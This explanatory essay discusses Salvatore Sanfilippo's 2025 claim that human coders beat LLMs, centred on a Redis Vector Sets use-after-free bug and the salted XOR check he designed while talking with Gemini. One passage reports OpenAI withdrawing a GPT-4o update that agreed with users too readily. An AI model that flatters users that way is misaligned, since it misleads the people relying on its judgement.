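# Salvatore Sanfilippo's 2025 essay "Human coders are still better than LLMs"

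## What did Sanfilippo claim, and what was he trying to fix?

"Human coders are still better than LLMs" is an essay that Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the database Redis, published on his blog, antirez, in late May 2025. An LLM, or large language model, is trained on large amounts of text and responds in text or code. Sanfilippo had spent the day on a bug in Redis and had discussed it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at that time Google's leading model. He was convinced that his ideas had been better than the model's, and he stopped work to write about it.

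Current AI, he wrote, is useful and even great, but "so incredibly behind human intelligence". He wanted to put this on record because balanced conversation about AI had lately become impossible. By the end of the essay the claim is narrower. Human creativity still has an edge, he concluded, because people can come up with "strange and imprecise solutions that can work better than others", and LLMs find that extremely hard. A model could be bad at inventing odd shortcuts and still come close to people in much else, so a story about one bug bears on the narrow claim far more directly than on the broad one. Nor did he call Gemini useless. It was very useful for checking his ideas, he wrote, and he wondered whether he had thought of them partly because he had a "smart duck" to talk to. (Programmers sometimes explain a bug aloud to a rubber duck and find the answer while explaining.)

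The blog shows a post's age in days instead of its date, so the essay was probably published on 29 or 30 May. On 7 June, The Star's *Human coders are still better than AI, says this expert developer* (2025) reprinted an article about it from the magazine Inc.

### The author and his use of LLMs

Sanfilippo built Redis in 2009 and worked on it until 2020. Redis is fast because it keeps its data in memory, and many programs use it for data they need immediately. He left to see more of his family and to write, and his writing included a novel about AI and universal basic income, as he later recalled on antirez. In December 2024 he returned to the company as an "evangelist", a go-between for the firm and its users. Sanfilippo (2024), in *Welcome back to Redis, antirez*, explained that he had begun a prototype of a new data type while still discussing the job. The prototype became Vector Sets,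 which contained the bug and was still new when he wrote the essay. He announced on antirez in early April 2025 that Vector Sets had become part of Redis, and it first shipped in Redis 8 in May, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *Scaling HNSWs*.

He had used LLMs throughout. In the December 2024 post he called Claude, Anthropic's model, a partner in reasoning, editing and coding. During his vector work, for example, he described a speed test he needed and had one he could run two minutes later. In the May essay he mentions an older post on coding with LLMs, from "almost two years" before. The gap was a little shorter, since he dates that post to January 2024 in a later entry on his blog, antirez.

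Sanfilippo had made a very similar complaint in a January 2024 post on antirez. He had used LLMs heavily since the arrival of ChatGPT, and they saved him hours on Python scripts and unfamiliar programming interfaces. In C, the language of Redis, he used them as little more than convenient documentation. As an example, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a Bloom filter, a compact structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set and occasionally answers yes by mistake. A good one needs several hash functions, which scramble data into random-looking numbers, and their outputs should be unrelated. GPT-4 wrote only two, and they resembled each other. When Sanfilippo then asked for one function that could produce many unrelated outputs, the result was much better. GPT-4 could write the function the filter needed, but did so only after he specified it.

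Sanfilippo had already given LLMs a chance before he wrote the 2025 essay, which makes it hard to dismiss as uninformed. He also had a settled view of where they fall short when he came to the chat with Gemini.

### What a Vector Set does

A Vector Set stores items, each with a vector (a list of numbers), and finds the items whose vectors are most similar to a given one. The Redis documentation describes it as similar to the sorted set, an older type in which each item has a single number as its score. The vectors usually come from an embedding model, which gives similar vectors to things with similar meanings. In an example from Redis' *README.md* for Vector Sets, a search of a set of words for those most similar to "apple" returns "apples", "pear" and "fruit" near the top. Users add items with the command VADD, remove them with VREM and search with VSIM.

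The simplest search compares the query with every stored vector, which gets too slow once there are millions of them. Vector Sets instead use a Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW) graph, in which each item is a node linked to nearby nodes. A search starts at one node, measures how far each of its neighbours is from the query, moves to the closest, and repeats until no neighbour is closer than the current node. In a single-layer graph, such a search can take many short steps, or stop at a node that is closer to the query than its neighbours but not the closest overall.

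Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*, deal with this by stacking the graph in layers. Every item appears in the bottom layer, layer zero. The algorithm picks each new item's highest layer at random, with exponentially lower probability for higher layers, so the upper layers hold few items and their links cover long distances. A search starts at the top, gets as close to the query as it can, then drops down a layer and continues. It covers most of the distance in a few long jumps and refines the result at the bottom. The expected number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of items. The drawback is that the answer is approximate, and the search occasionally misses a true nearest neighbour.

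In Redis' *hnsw.c*, the source file that holds Sanfilippo's version, a node has a one-in-four chance of rising to each further layer, so nodes appear in an average of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 4/3 layers. By default, a node can have up to 32 links at layer zero and 16 at each layer above, which makes the average limit about 37 links per node.

### Why the links have to run both ways

Sanfilippo wrote his HNSW code from scratch, and the bug depends on one way it differs from common practice. In his code, if node A links to node B at some layer, B must link back to A at that layer. He calls such links reciprocal.

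He wanted reciprocal links because they make it easier to delete nodes. To free a deleted node's memory, a program first has to remove every link that points to it. If all links are reciprocal, the node's list of neighbours is also the complete list of nodes that point to it. If one-way links are possible, that list can miss some of them, and the only way to find the rest is to search the whole graph. As Sanfilippo explained in a later post on antirez, many other implementations therefore mark the node as deleted but leave it in memory until they rebuild part of the graph, and some never free the memory.

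In the same post, he blamed the one-way links on a misreading of the 2016 paper, encouraged by its lack of clarity. That seems a bit unfair to the other implementers, because anyone who follows Malkov and Yashunin's insertion pseudo-code exactly will get one-way links. The algorithm links the new item and its neighbours in both directions, then shortens the list of any neighbour that has gone over its limit, but it never removes the matching link at the other end. He is right that the paper has no procedure for deletion.

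Keeping every link reciprocal makes insertion harder, since a new node's best neighbours may already have full lists of links. When a neighbour's list is full, Sanfilippo's code replaces its most distant node with the new one, but only if the new node is closer and the dropped node still has enough other links. The code removes the old link at both ends. If the new node still has too few links, the code relaxes these conditions and, as a last resort, lengthens a full node's list.

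To delete a node, the code removes it from each neighbour's list, tries to pair those neighbours with one another so that none is left isolated, and frees the memory immediately. Sanfilippo says a graph of millions of items can lose 95% of them this way and still give good search results.

### Why Redis saves the graph itself

Redis has to be able to save a Vector Set and load it back in two forms: the RDB file, a snapshot of the whole database on disk, and the RESTORE payload, a single value that a user sends to Redis with the RESTORE command. If Redis saved only each item and its vector, it would have to insert them all again on loading. Each insertion involves a search for good neighbours, and Sanfilippo estimated that this would make loading about 100 times slower.

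Published figures for Vector Sets suggest that his estimate was roughly right, though perhaps a little high. His later post gives an insertion speed of 5,000 items a second on a single thread, so inserting 3 million items would take ten minutes. According to the README, Redis loads a saved graph of that size in about 15 seconds, some 40 times faster. The two figures come from different tests, so the ratio is rough, but either speedup would justify saving the graph as it stands.

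In memory, each link is a pointer, which holds the neighbouring node's address. Addresses change each time the program starts, so saving them would be useless. Redis instead saves each node's vector, its unique integer ID, and the IDs of its neighbours at each layer. To load the graph, Redis first reads in all the nodes, with the neighbours' IDs in place of pointers. It then builds a table that maps IDs to addresses and uses it to replace the ID in every link with the corresponding address.

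### How a bad file leads to freed memory

All of this works as long as the saved data is sound. Redis files carry a checksum, a number computed from the contents, which reveals most accidental damage. It does little against an attacker who computes the right checksum for a malicious file. While Sanfilippo was away from Redis, his colleagues had added protection against corrupt RDB files and RESTORE payloads that pass the checksum. According to him, it was off by default and meant for users who wanted extra safety. Vector Sets now had to offer the same protection.

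The loading code in Redis 8.0.2, a version without his fix, does test the links in one respect. If a saved ID matches no node, loading fails. But suppose that corruption changes an ID in B's list from A's to that of some third node, C. C exists, so the load succeeds, and the graph now contains a link from A to B with no link from B to A. Trouble follows in three steps:

1. Redis loads the corrupted data, in which A links to B but B does not link back.
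2. A user deletes B. The deletion code goes through B's list to find the nodes that point to B, and A is not on it. Redis frees B's memory, and A's link to B survives.
3. A later scan of the graph reaches A and follows the link to the place where B used to be.

(Sanfilippo swapped the two letters in the essay's version of the third step.) The result is a use-after-free, a memory error in which a program follows a pointer to memory it has already released. The program may crash, or it may keep running and use whatever data now occupies that memory. Attackers look for these errors because they can sometimes choose that data.

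The deletion code is correct on its own. According to a comment above it, all links are guaranteed to run both ways, which is true of any graph Redis has built through ordinary insertions. But a graph read from a file had not gone through those insertions, and the loader did not check that its links ran both ways.

Sanfilippo's fuzzer, a program that feeds in randomly corrupted data to see what breaks, could trigger the bug. He also knew a simple fix, which was to check after loading that for every link from A to B, B's list also contained A. A debugging function in the same source file already did this. When he added such a check to the loader, the fuzzer no longer found the bug. But a Vector Set with 20 million items and default settings can have about 750 million links, and searching another node's list for each one roughly doubled the time to load a set of that size.

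He needed to confirm that every link had its counterpart, but in a small fraction of that time, so he asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether there was a very fast way to do it.

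## How did the check work, who thought of what, and did it ship?

Sanfilippo's first fix directly scanned B's list for every link from A to B, which raised the time to load 20 million vectors from 45 seconds to about 90. His post on antirez recounts the rest of the session in order, but it paraphrases the chat, so we know Gemini's side only through him.

He described the direct scan as O(N²), meaning its running time grows with the square of the number of items, N. His own timing rules this out. The square of 20 million is 400 trillion, and that many comparisons would take more than four days at a billion a second.

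The scan is in fact linear in N, because the length of a node's list does not depend on the size of the set. A parameter called M limits each node to 2M links at layer zero and M links at each layer above. Sanfilippo sets M to 16 by default in *hnsw.h*, so the usual limits are 32 and 16. The scan therefore makes at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 comparisons per node at layer zero, and the higher layers add about 85 on average. The cost does grow with the square of M, which may be what he had in mind. Users can raise M to 4,096, and with full lists the scan would then make up to 67 million comparisons per node at layer zero alone.

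In *Vector Sets and Similarity Search*, antirez writes that loading time also grows linearly with N, so at default settings the direct scan should slow loading by roughly the same factor for small and large sets.

### From sorted lists to a single register

Gemini's best suggestion was to sort the pointers in each list so that the check could use binary search, which halves the remaining candidates at each step and needs at most six comparisons for a list of 32. Sanfilippo already knew the method and doubted it would be faster on lists of 16 or 32 pointers.

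A rough calculation supports Sanfilippo's doubt. If all lists are full, the extra 45 seconds is about 60 nanoseconds for each of the 750 million links, roughly the time a processor waits for data from main memory. Binary search would reduce the comparisons, but the program would still have to fetch the neighbour's list and would need to sort all the lists first. Sanfilippo asked whether there was anything better, and Gemini offered no further ideas.

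He then proposed a hash table, a structure that stores keys and finds them quickly. For a link between A and B at level X, the loader would build the key A:B:X, with the larger address first so both directions give the same key. It would store the key the first time the link appeared and remove it the second time. Any key left at the end would belong to a link with no counterpart. The loader already goes through every link to turn IDs into pointers, so it could do this in the same pass, without searching any other node's list.

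Gemini's reply was favorable to the idea but listed the overhead of hashing and of building each key with snprintf(), a C function that formats text. It still ranked the table above the direct scan, even with sorted lists. Sanfilippo replied that the program could copy the pointers' raw bytes into a fixed-size key instead of formatting them as text, and Gemini's response supported this.

He reports no timing for the hash table, and it might have disappointed him. The 750 million links form about 375 million pairs. If the order of the nodes in the file is unrelated to their links, then halfway through the file the loader will have seen exactly one link from about half of those pairs. The table would then hold about 190 million 20-byte keys, or nearly 4 gigabytes. Each new link would also require accessing an unpredictable place in that table, so much of the waiting for memory would return.

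The exchange about fixed-size keys led Sanfilippo directly to the idea he kept. He told Gemini that the loader could combine all the keys in one fixed-size register by exclusive-or (XOR) instead of storing them. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. A number XORed with itself therefore gives zero, and the order of the operations doesn't matter. If every link appears once from each side, every key cancels out and the register ends at zero.

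Suppose three nodes, A, B and C, are all linked to one another at one level. The pair A–B has the four-bit value 1011, A–C has 0110 and B–C has 1100. The register starts at 0000.

| Link read | Value | Register, sound graph | Register, link from B to A missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1011 | 1011 | 1011 |
| A to C | 0110 | 1101 | 1101 |
| B to A | 1011 | 0110 | (no link to read) |
| B to C | 1100 | 1010 | 0001 |
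| C to A | 0110 | 1100 | 0111 |
| C to B | 1100 | 0000 | 1011 |

The register ends at zero for the sound graph and at 1011 for the damaged one, which is the value of the pair that appeared only once. The loader uses only a few bytes of memory and doesn't have to keep a table or revisit any node.

Sanfilippo's figures contain a small slip here. He gives the key as 8 + 8 + 4 bytes, for two pointers and a level, which adds up to 20, but he gives the register as 12 bytes. The slip didn't affect the outcome, because his next version used a register of a different size.

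### Why the first version was unsafe

Sanfilippo warned Gemini that different links might cancel one another by accident, and asked it to evaluate the risk. He was also thinking of attackers, since users who turn on this kind of protection often expect some defence against deliberately damaged files. Such files are a concern for Redis. According to its release notes, version 8.0.5, from November 2025, fixed a bug that could let an invalid Bloom filter cause reads and writes at arbitrary places in memory.

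Gemini explained that unmatched links could cancel out because pointers in one program tend to differ in only a few bits, so the XOR of two links could equal a third. Suppose three links have the raw values 0011, 0101 and 0110. The XOR of the first two is 0110, which the third cancels, so the register ends at zero even though none of the links has a counterpart. The check then accepts a corrupted graph, which is a false negative. Sanfilippo added that memory allocators, which decide where data goes in memory, are predictable enough for an outsider to guess the addresses.

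The raw version was weaker than either of them noted. Suppose nodes P and Q have higher addresses than R and S, and the pairs P–R, P–S, Q–R and Q–S all have one-way links at the same level. P and Q each appear twice in the first half of a key, and R and S each appear twice in the second half, so everything cancels whatever the actual addresses are. An attacker would only need to know which two nodes had the higher addresses, and a random guess would be right one time in three.

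Sanfilippo asked for improvements and again got, in his words, "no great ideas". His own answer was to scramble each key before it reached the register:

1. Choose a random salt S from /dev/urandom, the operating system's source of random numbers, and put it in front of every key to get S:A:B:X.
2. Run the result through murmur-128, a fast hash function with a 128-bit output, and XOR that output into a 128-bit register.
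3. Accept the graph if the register is zero at the end.

After hashing, similar addresses no longer give similar values, and an attacker who does not know S cannot work out which links would cancel. According to Gemini's favourable analysis, accidental cancellation was now much less likely, and an attacker would have to overcome the secret salt and control the pointers as well.

### How often the final version is wrong

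A graph in which every link appears exactly once from each side always gives zero, so the check never rejects a sound file. It can only err by accepting a bad one. Suppose that some links have no counterpart and that the salted hash is ideal, meaning that each key gets an independent, uniformly random 128-bit value. The register then ends at zero only if the last unmatched value equals the combination of the others. The chance of that is 2<sup>−128</sup>, or about 3 in 10<sup>39</sup>, however many unmatched links there are. An attacker who could submit a billion files a second for a century, each checked with a fresh salt, would have about one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of having a bad file accepted.

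Real hash functions fall short of this ideal. Sanfilippo thought the hash did not need to be cryptographic, meaning strong enough to withstand deliberate attack. But a salt does not protect against two keys that have the same hash under every salt, and in 2012 Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Daniel J. Bernstein showed how to build such collisions for MurmurHash. Exploiting them would have been difficult because the keys in Sanfilippo's plan contained memory addresses, which an attacker would also have had to control.

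The design also implies a gap that Sanfilippo does not mention and that no hash function can close. XOR records only whether a value has appeared an odd or even number of times. If A's list contains B twice and B's list does not contain A, the same hash enters the register twice and cancels, whatever the salt. If a user then deletes B, A keeps two pointers to freed memory, which is the original bug. Random corruption would rarely produce this pattern, but somebody could deliberately write it into a file. The direct scan would catch it, so the XOR check is faster but slightly weaker.

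The gap is easy to close. The loader could reject any list that contains the same node twice, which takes little work for lists of 32. Or, instead of using XOR, it could add the hash when a link runs from the lower ID to the higher and subtract it when the link runs the other way. Two links in the same direction would then leave twice the hash in the register instead of zero.

### Earlier uses of the technique

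Programmers and cryptographers had combined hashes by XOR for decades. In 1970 Albert Zobrist described a method for game programs that assigns a random number to each piece on each square and represents a board position by the XOR of the numbers in play. When a piece moves, the program XORs out the number for its old square and XORs in the number for its new one. In 1995 Mihir Bellare, Roch Guérin and Phillip Rogaway published XOR MACs, which authenticate a message by scrambling each of its numbered blocks with a secret key and XORing the results. The closest earlier work is a 2003 paper by Dwaine Clarke and colleagues on hashing multisets, collections in which an item can appear more than once. They used these hashes to check that a computer's memory returned the same data that a program had stored there, which also involves matching two sets of records. They gave one version based on XOR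 and another based on addition, which can handle repeated items. Sanfilippo mentions none of this work and may well have reached the idea on his own. He contributed the insight that a program could check for reciprocal links this way.

### What Redis shipped

When Sanfilippo published the essay, he had finished only the analysis and thought he would probably use the system. Redis did adopt a version of it. In Redis 8.0.2 (May 2025), the loading function takes only the graph and converts IDs to pointers. In 8.0.4 (October), it also takes two salts. The change arrived in either 8.0.3 (July) or 8.0.4, but the release notes don't list it under either version.

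The new hash is not murmur-128. Sanfilippo, in *mixer.h*, gives its purpose as "HNSW link integrity verification" and says that he designed it to resist collision attacks when the salts are unknown. It takes two 64-bit salts, the IDs of two nodes and a level, and works as follows:

1. It puts the smaller ID first, so that a link gives the same result from either end.
2. It starts two 64-bit values from the two salts and mixes the level into both.
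3. It mixes one ID into each value by multiplication and bit rotation.
4. It runs three rounds in which each value changes the other and the salts enter again.
5. It scrambles both values once more and returns them as a 128-bit result.

Two of its multipliers are the same constants that MurmurHash3 uses in its final step, so a little of the original plan survives.

The larger change is from pointers to node IDs. IDs do not depend on where the allocator places a node, which makes the check easier to reason about. But whoever writes the file chooses the IDs, which removes what Gemini had counted as a second obstacle for an attacker, the difficulty of controlling the pointers. The protection now depends on the secret salt and the quality of the mixing. Since the mixer is a purpose-built function, 2<sup>−128</sup> is best read as a design target.

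The code in Redis' *vset.c* that loads a saved Vector Set reads all the nodes, then draws 128 random bits, splits them into two salts and passes these to the function that resolves the links. If that function reports a failure, Redis frees the partly loaded set and the load fails. Each load uses new salts, so an attacker learns nothing useful for the next attempt from a failed one.

The mixer, the header and this code confirm the salt, the symmetrical 128-bit hash and its purpose. The register belongs in hnsw.c, where the links are resolved. The hash is the same from both ends of a link, as an XOR register requires, so Redis very probably uses one. None of the three files tests for a node that appears twice in the same list, so they do not show whether Redis fixed the gap described above.

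The check also seems to run on every load, although Sanfilippo had planned it for a protection that is normally off. The loading code draws the salts without reading any setting, and neither the function's arguments nor the graph structure in the header includes a switch for the check.

If so, it needs to add little load time. Sanfilippo's essay gives no load time for it, but the mixer allows a rough estimate. It performs 16 multiplications per link, or 12 billion for 750 million links. A processor core that completes one multiplication per cycle at 3 gigahertz would need about four seconds. The other operations would add to that, but the loader already has both IDs and does not have to fetch another node's list. For the set of 20 million vectors, the added load time should therefore be well below the direct scan's 45 seconds.

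## Does the episode support the claim, and how did readers respond?

Sanfilippo's session is good evidence for the essay's claim that he had better ideas than Gemini that day. It is much weaker evidence that such ideas are "extremely hard" for LLMs in general, and almost no evidence for the title's claim that human coders are better than LLMs.

### Did he out-think Gemini?

By Sanfilippo's account, he came up with better ideas than Gemini did. He asked it three times for something better, and it suggested only sorted lists. He thought of the hash table, the XOR register and the salted hash himself.

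The essay gives only Sanfilippo's account and includes no transcript, so readers can't see how he worded his questions or whether he missed something useful in the replies. There are still good reasons to believe him. He reports Gemini's sound objections as well as its failures, he offers it some of the credit at the end, and Redis later shipped a check based on his design.

A check with sorted lists would have caught the repeated link that his XOR check misses, but it would probably have been too slow for his purpose.

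He also chose which session to write about. In July 2025 he wrote on antirez that code reviews by Gemini and Claude had removed bugs from Vector Sets, but he did not write an essay using those reviews to argue that LLMs are better than human coders. So even if he describes the May session accurately, we learn little from it about how often he beat the model.

### How much credit does the "smart duck" deserve?

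Rubber-duck debugging works because explaining a problem forces the programmer to state every assumption, and a false one often becomes obvious once stated. Anand (2025) points out that the duck doesn't need to understand the explanation. Maggie Appleton also uses the term for a friend who listens and may ask a question, but leaves you to find the solution.

Demay thinks talking to an LLM is a different exercise from talking to a rubber duck, because the LLM answers. He argues that the duck's silence forces people to leave nothing vague, and that once they get replies, they are doing "assisted brainstorming".

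That description fits Gemini's role better, because a toy duck could not have offered the criticism that helped him. Gemini's criticism of the overhead of formatting keys as text led him to fixed-size keys, which his idea of using a single XOR register required.

The timing also supports his concession. When he opened the chat he had written only the direct scan, and every better idea came during the conversation. He had only just discovered the slowdown and might have found them alone with another hour's thought, but there is no way to know. The essay therefore compares what he and the LLM each contributed to a joint effort, not how well each works alone.

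That comparison still favours Sanfilippo. Gemini also had a partner, and it had his hash table to work from, but only he got from there to the register. The concession does undermine any suggestion that he would have done as well without the model.

Other programmers describe the same benefit. In *Define “prompt”*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, SLi (2025) recalls using early versions of ChatGPT to work out designs. The model's answers were often wrong, but its "ridiculous solutions" led SLi to approaches they would otherwise have missed. If this account is right, a model can help someone have an idea that the model could not have produced itself.

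A model used as a rubber duck can flatter its user. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it agreed with users too readily. Gemini was useful to Sanfilippo as a reviewer, but it didn't catch everything. He says it was "quite impressed" by the XOR register, and it also pointed out a real weakness in the idea. By his account, it then approved the final version, which used a salted hash. Both he and Gemini missed that a repeated link would still cancel.

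### What can one chat show about LLMs?

Sanfilippo's claim that such thinking is extremely hard for LLMs is about how often they would succeed across many problems and models, but the essay itself offers only one failure by one model. He did have evidence from outside this session. In his Bloom filter example from January 2024, a model could also build the right thing only after he had specified it.

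LLM answers are partly random, so a new chat with the same question might have gone differently. If Gemini would find the XOR check in a fraction *p* of new chats, its chance of failing in any one of them is 1 − *p*. By the usual 5% standard, a single failure rules out only values of *p* above 95%. Failures in 20 separate chats would have ruled out values above about 14%. Asking again within the same chat is a poor substitute, because each new answer builds on the earlier ones.

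A different model might also have done better. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 a week earlier, and Sanfilippo doesn't mention trying it or any other model.

#### Would a better question have helped?

Sanfilippo says he asked for a "super fast way" to check the links. The XOR check is suitable only if a tiny chance of error is acceptable, and he does not say he told Gemini at the start that it was. Anyone asked to speed up a safety check would normally assume it still had to be exact, and sorted lists are a sensible exact method. Sanfilippo knew that this protection was an optional extra and that a rare miss would do little harm. As the designer of Vector Sets, he could also decide to accept that risk.

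One reply is that much of the skill Sanfilippo describes is noticing which requirement can be relaxed. Gemini could have responded with a question about whether the check had to be exact.

The excuse also applies only to the first half of the session. After that, Sanfilippo had proposed the register and asked about accidental cancellation, so it was clear that he would consider an imprecise check, and Gemini's own reply had explained the weakness. The remedy was to hash each key with a secret salt, which is a routine defence. Since 2012, for example, Python has by default mixed a secret random value into its hashes of text so that attackers can't predict them. Yet Gemini had "no great ideas". This failure is more telling than the failure to think of XOR, because the problem was clear and had a well-known answer.

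Gemini may also have lacked information. Sanfilippo does not say how much of the code it saw, and in his July post on antirez he warned that showing a model only part of the code or context "destroys LLMs performance". Any missing context matters less here than it would for most bugs, because the task can be stated in one sentence: confirm, quickly and without much memory, that every link in a collection of lists has a counterpart. Gemini had enough information to criticise each of his proposals correctly.

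#### Is an expert the right comparison?

Sanfilippo was working on his own code and on a property he had introduced. In his antirez post about Vector Sets, he also recalls filling gaps in the research on HyperLogLog, a method that estimates how many different items a program has seen. HyperLogLog gives up exact answers to save a great deal of memory, so he already had years of practice with imprecise solutions.

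Sanfilippo had already used a technique similar to the XOR check in Redis. The DEBUG DIGEST command, which he wrote in the project's early years, fingerprints a whole database by combining hashes with XOR. He used XOR there because the order of the items doesn't affect the result. The link check needs that property too, but it mainly relies on matching entries cancelling out. Gemini may well have had Redis' public source code in its training data, but Sanfilippo had written it and knew why it worked.

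Testing an expert like Sanfilippo is fair if the aim is to learn whether humans still had an edge anywhere, since one person who can do what a leading model cannot is enough to show that they did. He is a poor choice for testing whether a company could replace its programmers, because many competent programmers would have accepted the sorted lists, or left the check off by default and put up with the slower loading.

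#### Is it creative to join known parts?

Sanfilippo built his check entirely from existing parts. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Sanfilippo's use of XOR to check links in an HNSW graph may be historically creative, but his claim requires only psychological creativity. He says that people can find strange solutions that work, and most such solutions are new combinations of things they already know.

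On this reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the knowledge it needed but did not recognise a common interview puzzle inside a bug report about graph links. In the puzzle, every number in a list appears twice except one, and the task is to find that one using almost no memory. The solution is to XOR all the numbers together. Gemini could surely have solved the puzzle if it had been posed directly.

It is hard to tell from one example whether the LLM has a fundamental limitation or only narrowly missed the idea. The missing step was short, particularly once the hash table had turned each link into a key that should appear twice. That makes the failure look worse, but also makes it more plausible that another attempt would have succeeded.

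Other evidence from the same month suggests that repeated attempts can make a large difference. Two weeks before the essay, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Using models older than Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 1969 method needs. With many attempts and a reliable test, then, LLMs could already contribute to strange solutions that work better than the known ones. The essay better supports the narrower claim that this was hard to do in an ordinary conversation.

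### Were human coders better in general?

The essay's title compares human coders and LLMs as groups, without naming a task or a measure. Shape of Code's *Comparing developer/LLM coding performance* (2025) calls claims that LLMs will soon outperform developers "meaningless", because there is no effective measure of how well developers perform. The same objection applies to the claim that human coders are still better.

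"Meaningless" goes a little too far, since researchers can compare people and models on a defined task, but which does better depends on the task. Duke University's *Large Language Models Can Outperform Human Programmers* describes a test of seven models, some of which the researchers compared with people in online programming contests. In the paper itself, Wenpin Hou and Zhicheng Ji report that GPT-4, with the best prompts, beat 85% of the human participants in most of the contests. But Futurism reported that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to solve most of the tasks in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test of more than 1,400 jobs from the freelance site Upwork.

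These results are compatible because contest problems are short and self-contained, whereas freelance jobs often involve changes to a large existing program. The human comparison groups also differed. The contests included weak entrants as well as strong ones, while OpenAI chose jobs that clients had paid freelancers to complete. Neither study included Gemini 2.5 Pro or tested the kind of design problem that Sanfilippo had.

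An average can also hide the size of errors and the variation in results, which matter most to an employer. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) measured both when it compared a frontier LLM with human experts on a data-analysis task. The experts did better on average and were more consistent. The study covers only one task, but it used several people, repeated attempts by the model, and scores that did not depend on a participant's judgement, all of which Sanfilippo's comparison lacked.

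Sanfilippo soon qualified the claim in his title. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, he wrote in a July 2025 discussion of his follow-up post that an LLM could not code as well as "a top human coder". He added that it could write a non-trivial program from the first character to the last without revising it, which few people can do. This position is much easier to defend because it compares LLMs only with the best programmers and allows that LLMs have strengths of their own.

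### Readers on Hacker News

Programmers were arguing fiercely about AI when the essay came out. A few days later, on 2 June, Willison (2025) linked to a post that made the opposite case, Thomas Ptacek's "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts". It had drawn 695 comments on Hacker News in two hours, which Willison thought might be a record even for arguments about AI. Sanfilippo exaggerated when he complained that balanced conversation had become impossible, but his complaint was understandable.

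Hacker News readers discussed his essay too. According to the Inc. article in The Star, they broadly agreed with him. It quotes three of them, without usernames:

- One compared LLMs to the old advice that the best way to get an answer online is to post a wrong one. The model's mistakes gave this reader something to correct.
- Another said that even code that was right only half the time saved work, because it left half as much to write.
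- A third, who has ADHD, found starting the hardest part. An LLM got the work to 20% or more, and finishing it was then much less stressful.

All three agree with Sanfilippo that LLMs are flawed but useful. None of them mentions creativity or says that people find better solutions than models do. The first resembles his remark about the smart duck, and SLi's experience, because the wrong answer helps the reader reach a right one. The second leaves out the time needed to find which half is wrong. This can be short for a script, but in code that manages memory, as Redis does, it can exceed the time saved.

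### "AI really can't code"

The Inc. article said that Sanfilippo's post strongly disputed the arguments of two technology executives, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and supported critics who think that "AI really can't code".

The essay does not support the claim in its title. In the session Sanfilippo describes, he wanted a faster method and discussed designs with Gemini. He does not mention asking it to write any code, so the session did not test Gemini's coding ability.

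The executives' statements were also mostly about something else. Inc. wrote that Zuckerberg planned to fire mid-level coders and use AI instead. Mind Matters (2025) reports a different claim, that AI would write half of Meta's code within a year. In January 2025, Zuckerberg also told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. He was predicting what AI could do, and he did not announce any dismissals with that prediction.

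Inc. was closer with Amodei, who said in March that AI might be writing essentially all code within 12 months. But he added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. If a company had AI write every line from designs by people like Sanfilippo, Amodei's prediction would come true there and the essay's conclusion would still hold.

Inc. reported that Sanfilippo was not anti-AI and used LLMs routinely, and it quoted most of his final paragraph. But it left out his closing thought that he may have found his ideas because he had a smart duck (the LLM) to talk to, and it told readers that Gemini could not "really help much". It also attributed his complaint about unbalanced conversation to the billions invested in AI and the threat to jobs, neither of which he mentions.

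Sanfilippo is partly to blame for how readers took the essay, since anyone who saw only the title and the phrase "so incredibly behind human intelligence" could reasonably expect it to be about how badly AI codes. Inc. ended its article by advising companies to check an AI's work two or three times before using it. The advice is sensible, but in Sanfilippo's session Gemini did most of the checking, looking for flaws in his ideas.

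## How have his view and the evidence changed since May 2025?

Over the next fourteen months, Sanfilippo changed his mind much more about who should write code than about who should have the ideas. The evidence on whether AI can find inventive solutions changed more than his view did. By November 2026, AI had answered questions that specialists had been unable to answer for decades.

### From chat windows to coding agents

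In July 2025, seven weeks after the essay, Sanfilippo was already more positive about LLMs' ideas. He wrote on antirez that an LLM would sometimes propose "stupid paths" and at other times "incredibly bright ideas". He was more critical of their unsupervised work, saying that on anything nontrivial they tended to write fragile programs that were larger and more complex than necessary.

He advised programmers to stay in the loop and to give the best models as much of the code as possible, along with the goals and a warning about bad solutions that look good. He advised against coding agents, in which an LLM edits files and runs commands itself. He preferred to copy code by hand between his terminal and the model's web page so that he could see every change. But he added that this "will inevitably change", and promised to be the first to switch when agents did superb work.

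In August he wrote on antirez that a plateau in AI progress was "possible and very credible". According to his year-end reflections on the site, on 20 December he was still using LLMs only through their web pages, and LLMs had not yet had their "move 37" moment. The term refers to a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win the game. Sanfilippo doubted that such a moment was impossible for LLMs and thought it might come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. His example was making a program faster, which he had also asked Gemini to do in May.

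Three weeks later he switched to agents. In "Don't fall into the anti-AI hype", published on antirez on 11 January 2026, he described four jobs that he had done in hours instead of weeks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

- It added support for international text to linenoise, his library for editing command lines, and built an emulated terminal to test it.
- It reproduced and fixed timing failures in Redis' tests that appeared only now and then.
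- It wrote a 700-line C library that runs a small embedding model, in five minutes. The library was about 15% slower than PyTorch, a standard tool for such models.
- It received the design document for his recent changes to Redis Streams, a data type that works like a log, and reproduced his work in 20 minutes or less.

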